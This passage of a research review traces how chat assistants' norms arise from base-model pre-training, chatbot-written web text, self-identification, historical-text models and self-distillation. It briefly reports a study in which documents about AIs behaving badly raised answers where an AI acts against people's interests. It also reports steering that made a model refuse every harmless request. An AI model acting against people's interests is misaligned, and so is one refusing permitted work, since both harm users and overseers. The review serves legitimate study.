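URIAL did worst on the second turn, probably because its examples all stop after one reply. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. These models, at least, were better at copying a second turn than at working out how to handle one without an example. The 2021 prompt had conversations of many turns, including one with an increasingly annoyed user, so its models had more to copy.

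Zhao and colleagues also tried every combination of the three examples, with and without the written rules. More examples improved first-turn scores, while the rules made almost no difference. But MT-Bench measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, so a rule against harmful content is unlikely to affect the scores. Testing the same sixteen prompts on the 200 malicious requests would show whether the refusals came from the rules, from the reply about torture, or from the tone of the other two examples.

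## The helper a base model already contains, and what earlier chatbots added

The shortest common frame is a user label, a request, and an assistant label with nothing after it. It contains no rules, sample replies or description of the speaker. Any manners in the reply must come from the labels, the layout and the text the model learned from.

### Refusals under a bare frame

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that a model learns to refuse only in fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless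 ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

The low figure for harmless requests matters as much as the 48% because it shows that the content of the request affected the reply. A model that wrote "I cannot" out of confusion would do so about equally often for both kinds of request.

However, two of the three models are doubtful examples of base models. Qwen handled the formatting marks of its own chat version well, although such marks are rare in ordinary web text. Commenters on the post pointed out that for Qwen2, the next version, the developers had added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to the pre-training data. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pre-training data. Either choice could make refusals more likely.

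LLaMA 1 is a better test because its developers collected all its web pages before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. With only the two labels, LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. The length and moralising probably came from the ChatGPT conversations in Vicuna's training data, but the tendency to refuse did not depend on ChatGPT.

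In the comments on the post, someone reported the same test on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a dataset that predates ChatGPT by about two years. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the tester added Vicuna's system prompt, which introduces a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia refused all of the requests.

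The added sentences offer help and don't mention harm. As with the 2021 prompt, a description of a polite helper seems to have brought out refusals that nobody had asked for. But many of Pythia's replies were "incompetent refusals", which state that the model doesn't understand or can't do the task. People online often decline this way simply because they don't know the answer. A model that responds this way to a request for a weapon may do the same with a request for a recipe, and the tester gave no figure for harmless requests with the system prompt. Without that figure, we can't tell from the 100% whether the model was following a norm against causing harm.

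*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of harmful requests. The table shows the results together.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three base models, average | 48% | 3% |
| Their chat versions, average | 90% | 3% |
| LLaMA 1 7B base | About half | – |
| Pythia 12B base, labels only | 13% | – |
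| Pythia 12B base, with system prompt | 100% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 21% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 99% | 1% |

If refusals in base models came mainly from ChatGPT's output, later models should refuse more. But Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, refused less than LLaMA 1. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the two models received different requests, and Kissane and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can change a base model's refusal rate a lot.

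These rates also seem to conflict with the URIAL tests, in which Llama-2 base models mostly failed to refuse under a bare template that didn't label anyone an assistant. One commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant", so part of the norm may come from the label. The two studies also scored replies differently. One rated their safety, while the other checked their opening phrases, a method that would count a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal. Running the same requests with "Assistant", "Henchman" and "Answer" as labels would show how much the word matters.

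Both groups also examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model writes makes refusals more likely. Kissane and colleagues found that a chat model's direction also made its base model more likely to refuse, and concluded that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was less clear.

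Du and colleagues tried the transfer the other way, adding the base model's direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat model then refused only 8% of harmless requests, whereas adding its own direction made it refuse all of them. Post-training had apparently added a way of refusing that the base model lacked. Neither group tested a model trained only on its own dialogues. Its only examples of refusal would be those the base model already writes, so it may keep the older mechanism, along with the bluntness and claims of incompetence.

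### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the same idea to look for a whole character. They had three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For every role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A second model judged whether each reply was in character. They then averaged the chat model's activations over the words of the replies that passed to get the role's vector.

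The group then collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model acting as its ordinary self, and averaged those activations too. The axis is the difference:

v = a − (1/N) × Σ rᵢ

Here a is the average for the default Assistant, rᵢ is the vector for role i, and N is the number of roles the model fully played. The direction v points from the average character towards the Assistant.

A difference like this exists for any character, so the group also checked whether this one was important. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors alone. That direction had consultants, reviewers and evaluators at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other. It was close to the Assistant Axis in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction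 and 0 means unrelated). Inside the models, these roles therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

To find out what the direction means before post-training, Lu and colleagues took the axes from two chat models and added them to the activations of the matching base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. A base model doesn't reliably take turns, so they gave it the start of a self-description to continue, either "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They sampled 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength, and a language model sorted them into categories.

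As steering towards the Assistant grew stronger, more continuations of "My job is to" described supportive professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and far fewer described a spiritual or religious purpose. Continuations of the other opening mentioned more agreeable traits, such as being friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

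The group concludes that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires associations such as being an AI later. Therapists and consultants are closer to the counselling style in parts of the 2021 prompt than to a help desk. Both advise one person at a time without taking over the decision, much as a chat assistant does. Novels, advice columns and consultants' websites also portray these jobs, so the resemblance doesn't show that a model learned its manners from therapy transcripts.

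The group extracted the axis from chat models, so although the experiment shows that the direction has a related meaning in a base model, it doesn't show that the base model would produce this helper when given the labels "User" and "Assistant". The group also passed the Gemma chat model's replies through its base model and found almost the same main dimensions. This shows that the base model represents the characters in similar ways when it processes text the chat model wrote, but it doesn't show that the base model would generate those characters itself.

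In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection by extracting directions from base models. They used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from 17 points in its pre-training and studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Instead of using a system prompt, they described a character in the third person, such as someone named Alex who wants to cause harm, and asked what the character would do in some situation. They computed each trait's direction from the difference in activations between opposite characters.

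Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, though humour barely emerged even by the end. The early directions still changed the finished chat model's behaviour in the expected way when added to it. Their cosine similarity to the final base model's directions was only about 0.3, so later pre-training refined them a good deal. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the impolite trait, which fits the courteous tone of its demonstrations.

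These results make it more plausible that a chat model's character draws on material from pre-training. But they concern single traits and do not identify an Assistant direction in a base model. They can't separate human sources from chatbots either, because OLMo-3's training text contains much about ChatGPT, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 also came out after ChatGPT.

### Norms that another company wrote down

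OpenAI trained ChatGPT with answers and ratings from people who had instructions about what a good answer is. People then posted ChatGPT's replies on the web. If a later base model is trained on those pages, a developer who writes no rules can still get a chat model that follows some of the rules OpenAI wrote.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic tests contaminated the supply. It warns that nobody can rule out that more recent base models, such as those in the Llama and Mistral families, were trained on other models' output.

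In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train models on. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

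Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. In the simplest form of the correction,

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of all pages, and that it flags 4% of human-written pages and 80% of machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.20 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or about 21%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two detectors, whose error rates could vary with factors such as language and type of website. They estimated the false alarm rates using pages from before 2022, because hardly any of those could contain text from a language model.

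The text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least central websites, which have the fewest links from important sites and include those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6% of pages on the most central websites. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) counts websites on which nearly all the text appears to be machine-written. These sites made up 2.0% of the total in late 2022 and 25.0% by early 2025. The later figure is higher than the estimate for pages at that time, perhaps because *DeGenTWeb* covers mainly publishing and commercial sites.

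Neither figure measures how many chatbot norms a base model can learn. A roofing contractor's page that ChatGPT wrote may have a chatbot's tone, but it doesn't include a conversation with a user, so it can't show how a chatbot declines a request or responds to an insult. Developers also filter training data, which changes how much chatbot-written text it contains. The DCLM-fasttext filter favours pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4, so the pages it keeps probably include a larger share of chatbot-written text than a random sample would.

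Counts of chatbots' stock phrases are more direct evidence about the norms. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched four collections of training text for these phrases. The Pile and the newer Dolma were for pre-training. The other two were for post-training the OLMo 2 models, and the table includes the one for supervised fine-tuning. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Fine-tuning dialogues |
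|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 |

Dolma has about 2.6 trillion tokens, so its rate for the first phrase implies roughly 730 occurrences. The fine-tuning dialogues are about 4,000 times smaller and contain more than twice as many. But developers can easily delete pages that contain such a phrase, while chatbots' politeness or hedging would remain on other pages. Low counts therefore show that the phrase is rare, but are weaker evidence that the politeness and hedging are rare too.

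### Who the base model thinks is speaking

Šekrst also sampled from small base models to see which speaker appeared. One prompt format used only the labels "Q:" and "A:", with questions such as whether "you" are conscious. Pythia-410M, trained on the Pile, usually continued as a person, such as someone discussing meditation or replying to an interviewer. Across all the prompt formats, only 62 of its 42,500 continuations contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and a manual check found that all 62 were accidental.

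OLMo 2 1B's training corpus includes chatbot transcripts, but under the bare frame the base model wrote as an AI in only 0.8% of samples. Across the frames, 74% of its first-person AI speech came when the frame began a story about a chatbot. The base model had learned to write about chatbots but did not usually write as one. Supervised fine-tuning raised first-person AI speech across the frames from 1.8% to 31.1%.

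Newer and larger base models behave differently. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong asked nine base models who they were, using the labels "User" and "Assistant" and no system prompt. OLMo-3-32B named an AI product in half of its answers, claiming to be GPT in 25.6% of samples, Claude in 4.0%, DeepSeek in 4.0% and Gemini in 2.3%. GPT was the most common identity in every base model except Pythia. The two Qwen 3.5 base models also often gave their own name, which suggests that their developers included identity data in pre-training.

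Several differences could explain the contrast with OLMo 2 1B. OLMo-3-32B is much larger, its corpus is newer, and the label "Assistant" points more clearly to a chatbot than "A:". The OLMo-3-32B corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Many of those mentions must be news and commentary, from which a model can learn that assistants are often called ChatGPT without seeing how ChatGPT behaves.

Zhong then fine-tuned OLMo-3-32B on 1,000 everyday requests with answers from different writers, after removing rows that named a model or a laboratory. Answers by Claude Sonnet 4 raised the model's claims to be Claude to 52.8%, compared with 2.8% after human-written answers. Answers by GPT-4o raised claims to be GPT to 70.5%. Surprisingly, even the human-written answers, which served as the control, raised claims to be GPT from 25.6% to 45.5%. Training a base model to answer questions seems to make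 it act as an assistant more often, and the assistant its corpus mentions most is ChatGPT. A developer who deletes every product name from self-distilled dialogues could therefore still get a model that calls itself ChatGPT.

Style may link text to identity. When Zhong rewrote Sonnet's answers in a crude "caveman" style, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of three chat models. In a follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, one model wrote in imitation of another. Models trained on its answers picked up the imitated style but still tended to claim the identity of the actual writer, so some subtler feature of the text must also matter. Zhong's experiment used one training run per condition and 22 questions, so small differences between conditions mean little.

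A model can learn to use another model's name without adopting its norms. Zhong trained a Qwen chat model on Claude's answers until it claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, then asked it about sensitive Chinese topics. The model kept Qwen's positions, calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on that subject, while Claude hedged in all five. Qwen's earlier post-training may have fixed those positions, and a base model might change more easily.

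Contamination is harder to measure in finished chat models, because their developers may have trained them on a competitor's answers or taught them a name. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that 190 models gave a name other than their own in about 8% of answers, most often ChatGPT or Claude, though the median model did so in under 1%.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides better evidence that text about AI can change a model's conduct, because its experiments varied the pre-training text itself. A model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers (roughly, ones in which the AI acts against people's interests) to 45% of one set of questions. Adding invented documents about AIs behaving well lowered this to 9%, and adding documents about AIs behaving badly, at about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%. Removing text about AI also reduced misaligned answers. The added documents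 described AI systems and were not chatbots' ordinary output, so the result doesn't measure contamination by chatbot output. But it gives a developer who adds no norms of their own reason to doubt that a recent corpus's descriptions of AI are harmless.

### What models from before ChatGPT can settle

Results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that a base model can refuse harmful requests without having seen ChatGPT do so, and that a short description of a polite assistant can make refusals much more common. Anthropic's 2021 base models support the same conclusion with more natural conversations.

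Comparing older models with recent ones can't show how much of a recent model's behaviour comes from chatbots, because the models also differ in size, filtering and amount of training. Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1's odd refusals may simply reflect its weaker abilities. The older models' refusals can't be traced to a particular human genre either, because their corpora contain customer service, fiction about robots and forum posts by people who didn't know the answer, any of which could supply an "I can't". Text from before ChatGPT also includes messages from scripted bots, such as those that post removal notices on Reddit, though people wrote those scripts too. Only a cutoff before computers would exclude all such bots.

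A fairer comparison would train two base models of the same size, with the same filters, one on web pages archived in 2021 and the other on pages archived in 2026. Because the web's subjects have changed too, a third model should train on the 2026 pages minus those a detector flags as chatbot-written. If the third model's refusals resembled the first's more than the second's, chatbot text would be the likely cause of the difference. The detector would also remove some human writing by mistake. If it did so more often with formulaic prose, the third corpus could lose many genuine help-desk pages, and researchers could not separate the influence of chatbots from that of customer service.

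## Chat models built only from historical text

Several groups have trained language models on text that predates chatbots, web forums, help desks and nearly all writing about computers. If a chat model made this way apologises before it declines a request, the habit must come from an older genre, from the people and programs that built the chat version, or from later text included in the corpus by mistake.

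Older genres such as letters, advice columns and catechisms (religious teaching in questions and answers) could supply habits for responding to requests. But in 1930 "assistant" meant someone who worked in a shop or a laboratory, and there were no transcripts of conversations between a human and a bot. The usual practice of framing a base model's text as such a transcript would therefore suggest little to a model from that period, so its builders have to teach it what a chat is.

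### Talkie's manuals and its modern judge

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also made a chat version by post-training the model in three steps. They avoided ready-made instruction data because it would bring in modern knowledge, style and expectations about how an assistant behaves.

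The developers made pairs of instructions and responses from old works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables. These works included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859 and a letter-writing manual from 1900. The developers then fine-tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.

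The choice of books probably affected the model's manners. Writers of etiquette manuals explain what people approve of, which users of moderated forums often leave unsaid. Letter-writing manuals usually include sample letters for apologising and declining, while encyclopedia entries aren't addressed to anyone in particular, so a model trained mostly on encyclopedias would probably be more impersonal than one trained on letters.

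The second step was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. Levine and colleagues generated prompts for summarising documents, answering questions and continuing conversations. Talkie wrote the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. During training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five on prompts not used for training. Because Claude's judgements also guided the training, part of the rise may reflect its preferences.

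Finally, talkie's developers generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, selected the better ones and fine-tuned talkie on them to make its conversation smoother. Claude Opus 4.6, a modern model, therefore also influenced what the conversations were about and how they developed.

An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common in web articles, after preference training. Levine and colleagues cite this as an example of feedback from a modern AI making talkie less true to its period. Old cookbooks and manuals contain lists, so the base model could already write them, but the AI judge's feedback probably made talkie use them much more often.

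A small preference can have a large effect if training applies it repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a model's replies are lists, and that a judge, which writes no replies itself, picks the list 80% of the time when choosing between a list and ordinary prose. If the model learned to match the winning replies exactly, about 3% of its replies would be lists after one round, 12% after four and 54% after eight.

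Levine and colleagues hope to use historical base models as judges in future, which would remove this influence.

### TypewriterLM's answers in old words

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern language out of the answers themselves. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. They built each training answer from a historical passage and applied a strict test to its vocabulary. If p is the passage, V(p) the set of words in it, and A a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", then every word of the answer had to be derivable from

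V(p) ∪ A

The symbol ∪ means that a word may come from either set. Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. A program allowed for scanning errors and different word endings, then discarded answers that failed these checks.

The group used a language model as a judge to help select 1,000 of the best answers. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction to fit each answer, and people reviewed the instructions for modern knowledge and historical coherence. To make a larger set, the group fine-tuned the historical base model on these pairs to write an instruction for any answer. The fine-tuned model then wrote instructions for many more historical answers, and a judge model filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs. Li and colleagues used a similar procedure with web text, also starting with an answer and having a model guess the request.

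Luo and colleagues fine-tuned one version of TypewriterLM on the larger set and another on the 1,000 reviewed examples plus 30 longer dialogues. Half of these dialogues came from catechisms and literary exchanges by writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with the original speeches used as the assistant's replies. Politicians' answers to hostile questions are unusual training data for a chat assistant, and might teach it to be formal, evasive or both.

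The vocabulary test blocks modern terms but is much less effective at blocking modern conversational norms. For example, "I am sorry, but I cannot help you" would pass if the passage contained "sorry" and "help". The test also doesn't control word order, answer length or the choice of passages. Claude's 1,000 instructions may have had a wider influence, because they taught the base model what a user's request looks like.

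The two versions did fairly well against GPT-1900, another historical model, whose builders trained it on answers that modern models wrote freely. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to 376 requests that a historical model could reasonably handle. It chose the version trained on the small set over GPT-1900 46.5% of the time, and the version trained on the large set 42.0%. In a separate test of following exact instructions, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900. The version trained on the large set was also close to talkie on three of four measures, while the other was significantly worse than talkie on all four. Answers restricted to old words were therefore enough to teach the models some of how to respond to requests.

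When asked what "fellow" means, the model trained on the small set begins by saying that the word "is a noun, and, as such, applies only to two or more persons". Its answer about "gear" uses nearly the same formula. Both sound like an old grammar or dictionary, and none of the nine published definitions opens with a greeting, praise for the question or an apology. This fits the idea that the model imitates the style of its source genre, but requests for definitions rarely call for politeness or refusal.

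### What "uncontaminated bootstrapping" involved

Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. In the project's description, the builders call their method of making chatbots "uncontaminated bootstrapping" and say it aims at "minimizing interference with the normative judgments acquired during pretraining". They wanted to study those judgements. According to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the project's page, they regarded the racism and misogyny that the models reproduce as useful evidence about the past, and planned to give only researchers access.

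There is less evidence about how they fine-tuned the models. In *History LLMs*, a blog post about the project and a related workshop, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth state that the group pre-trained and fine-tuned its models only on texts available before each cutoff. But in a Hacker News thread of the same name, a reader who linked to the project's detailed notes summed up the method as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful". If the summary is right, the group used a modern model in the fine-tuning. The summary doesn't specify whether GPT-5 wrote the questions, wrote the answers or chose among them, and modern norms would enter the models differently in each case.

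Other readers in the thread formed different impressions from a few sample answers. One who had taught nineteenth-century history thought they sounded Victorian, though more like books than conversation. Another found them tame compared with common opinions of the period, which might reflect modern influence or the views of the educated people who wrote most of the published text.

The three projects gave modern models different jobs:

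| Model and stage | Source of the answers | Source of the requests | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, first step | Historical reference works | Made from the same works | Builders chose the books |
| Talkie, preference training | Talkie | Prompts generated for each type of task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Talkie, final chats | Talkie | Claude Opus 4.6 | Builders kept the better chats |
| TypewriterLM, small set | Words from historical passages; some speeches and dialogues | Mostly Claude Opus | Judge model and human reviewers |
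| TypewriterLM, large set | Words from historical passages | Fine-tuned historical base model | Judge model |
| Ranke-4B | Unclear; GPT-5 took part by one reader's account | Unclear | Unclear |

Talkie's preference training is the closest to self-distillation because the model learned from its own replies. Talkie's listicles suggest that a filter can introduce a modern habit even when the corpus contains almost no modern text. TypewriterLM shows a different weakness, since a developer can carefully keep modern influence out of the answers and still let a modern model choose the questions.

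A reader of the Ranke-4B thread suggested a frame that would avoid both problems, "Correspondence between a gentleman and a knowledgeable historian". A researcher could put this heading before a request, sample replies from talkie's base model, and count the apologies and refusals without fine-tuning or a judge. *Introducing talkie* and *A Language Model from 1913* give no such counts. If the replies often apologised before declining, that habit would be older than help-desk chat. The word "gentleman" would encourage courteous replies, so the researcher should also try a plainer frame, such as letters between two people who have never met.

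### Text from after the cutoff

The argument from old text depends on the text really being old. The 7-billion-parameter version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, although its corpus was supposed to end in 1930. The 13-billion-parameter model knows some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for phrases from later periods, but some later text got through. It can come from a misdated modern document, or from an introduction or footnote that an editor added to an old book.

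Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to long-running publications. Their filter used one date per source, and for a series this could be the year of its first volume. The filter therefore let through a passage about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, from a report series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. It also let through the Civil Rights Act of 1964, from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

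To measure such leaks, the group asked the models about 1,744 historical events and used another model to check whether each answer added correct information beyond what was in the question. For events after the cutoff, the chat version of talkie did so 0.9% of the time, and the version of TypewriterLM trained on the large set 0.6%. These rates may be too low, because the models also did poorly on events from before their cutoffs. Talkie gave the right year and a correct detail for only 34.5% of those events, and TypewriterLM for 6.2%.

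In a Hacker News discussion (iamwil, 2025), Göttlich wrote that the Ranke-4B group drops documents with doubtful dates. When a document has several possible dates, the group uses the latest. During training, it checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not after it.

These checks all test for facts, and norms are much harder to detect. A modern editor might, for example, apologise in a preface for an author's views without mentioning any event after 1913. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into their model, and that someone would have to draw out and judge particular responses to find them. Still, the leaks found by these checks are small compared with the amount of machine-written text in recent web corpora, and the leaked documents that Luo and colleagues traced are official records, which contain no chatbot dialogue.

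### Period style and period values

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, novels and textbooks. Each question comes with a date and a setting, and often the kind of book and the author's background. Some ask for a line of dialogue, which depends on period manners, such as how young people spoke to their parents.

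In one test, the group measured whether a model gave the real historical answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model had the best overall score. On questions that call for a short passage in a given setting, it ranked the real answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a version of talkie trained on web text. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. Since the two models share a design, most of this difference probably comes from their training text.

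The results changed when the models had to write their own answers. The group scaled the scores for written passages so that authentic historical answers would average 90. The chat version of talkie scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. The strongest commercial models were good at period style but often overdid it. They put "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and made women in novels excessively pious. They seem to exaggerate the norms that people associate with the past.

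Frames also mattered in this test. When the group gave GPT-5.4 the right questions but with frames from other questions, its score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

For another part of the benchmark, the group trained a classifier to tell authentic historical prose from language models' imitations, and used it to score each model's writing from 0 to 100 for authenticity. Talkie's base model scored 32.6 and its chat version 32.1, so post-training with Claude as judge made almost no difference on this measure. The base model's low score is more surprising, because it had read almost no modern text. Some of what the classifier detects as machine writing may therefore come from the way language models generate text, or from scanning errors, rather than from imitating chatbots. Fine-tuning can change much of it, since it raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.9 to 88.4.

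Underwood and colleagues also describe a test that would measure norms directly. A researcher would check how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes when the frame gives another date, country or genre. They think none of the models they tested is accurate enough yet to be a firm basis for this test.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came closer to testing moral values, though they were mainly interested in people. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Talkie and GPT-5.5 each completed the sentences with a moral verdict and a reason. The researchers then asked 240 people in the United States and Britain each to predict one model's completions and to chat with that model.

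Before the task, both groups of participants thought people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. The average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale among participants who interacted with talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who interacted with GPT-5.5. Talkie's answers evidently changed how participants saw the past, which suggests the model expressed values they found worse than expected.

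These completions are indirect evidence about the model because the group sampled many for each sentence and kept one that was clear, short and possible to guess, favouring the position the model took most often. That selection is reasonable for a prediction game, but it would remove long hedges and refusals to judge, the habits that matter most here. A model can also have the opinions of 1930 and the manners of a modern chatbot. Zhong's Qwen model showed a similar split when it called itself Claude but kept Qwen's positions on Taiwan.

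### Scanning, subject matter and survival

A historical corpus differs from a web corpus in text quality as well as date. All of talkie's training text came from paper, and programs that turn page images into text make mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional scanning programs achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the corpus is meant to exclude.

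Cleaning the text can also remove evidence of how people talked. Luo and colleagues discarded paragraphs shorter than 100 characters from their largest source, a collection of Harvard Library books, to remove scanning fragments. In a novel, a short reply such as "I am sorry, sir, we have none left" is often its own paragraph, so the rule may have deleted many of the brief exchanges in which people apologise, decline and thank one another.

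If TypewriterLM is formal, this may reflect the genres that libraries keep more than the manners of 1913. Harvard's books make up 97.7% of its corpus. A specialised collection of English dialogues makes up only about one token in 80,000, although novels, plays and trial records also contain dialogue.

Libraries and archives also hold only part of what people wrote, and most of what people said was never written down. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth cite Ahmad's argument that historical models inherit inequalities in which records survived, which ones institutions digitised and which languages dominate. The history teacher in the Hacker News thread pointed out that good transcripts of nineteenth-century speech come mostly from formal settings such as courts and parliaments. Another reader suggested private letters as a closer match to written chat, but the published collections are mostly of famous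 people's letters. A model can't learn directly from exchanges that never reached the archive, just as it can't learn directly from deleted forum comments.

Levine and colleagues trained the web version of talkie with the same design and amount of computation as the historical version, which controls for size but not for these differences. The web version did better on standard tests, and removing questions that a person in 1930 could not have answered closed only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and subject mix explain some of the rest. Yakura and colleagues note that their comparison with GPT-5.5 has the same limitation, since no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

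The models are also small by current standards. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at about the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. But *Chronologic* still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie, even though its commercial models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Size matters for norms because, in Askell and colleagues' experiments, larger models responded more strongly to a prompt that only implied how an assistant should behave. A historical model that fails to refuse a harmful request may lack a norm against helping, or it may be too weak to work out what kind of person is supposed to be answering.

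## What training on its own dialogues keeps, strengthens and adds

In theory, fine-tuning a base model on dialogues that it wrote itself adds nothing if the developer samples without a frame and keeps every dialogue. Any systematic change must then come from a frame, a filter, or settings that alter how the program samples. In practice, training also adds noise, and it can spread a habit to situations that the dialogues never covered.

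### Why a model learns nothing new from its own samples

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes dialogue x, and q(x) the probability after training. Fine-tuning looks for the q that gives the sampled dialogues the highest average log-probability. With unlimited samples from p, that average is

Σ p(x) log q(x) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − D_KL(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second, the KL divergence from context distillation, is smallest when q equals p, so the best q is p. If the model apologises in 60% of its refusals, 60% of the sampled refusals contain an apology, and the model that fits them best also apologises 60% of the time. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory of repeated retraining on this result, assuming that each new model fits its training samples exactly.

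To change the model systematically, a developer has to train it on text that differs from what it would write anyway. The developer can do this by sampling dialogues after a frame C and deleting C before training. The best fit to those dialogues is p(x | C), so the model learns to behave by default as it did with the frame.

The model takes on everything the frame changed, including side effects. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied models that taught themselves with extra information in the teacher's prompt, such as the solution to a maths problem. The training was meant to improve five reasoning models but made them worse at long chains of reasoning.

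### Noise and drift

Developers can only sample a limited number of dialogues, so a habit's frequency in the sample can differ from its frequency in the model's output. If a model apologises in 60% of its refusals, the share in a sample of 100 refusals will typically differ from 60% by about five percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by half a point. Rare norms are more likely to be lost. A habit that appears in 1% of dialogues is missing from about 37% of samples of 100 dialogues, and a model that fitted such a sample exactly would lose it.

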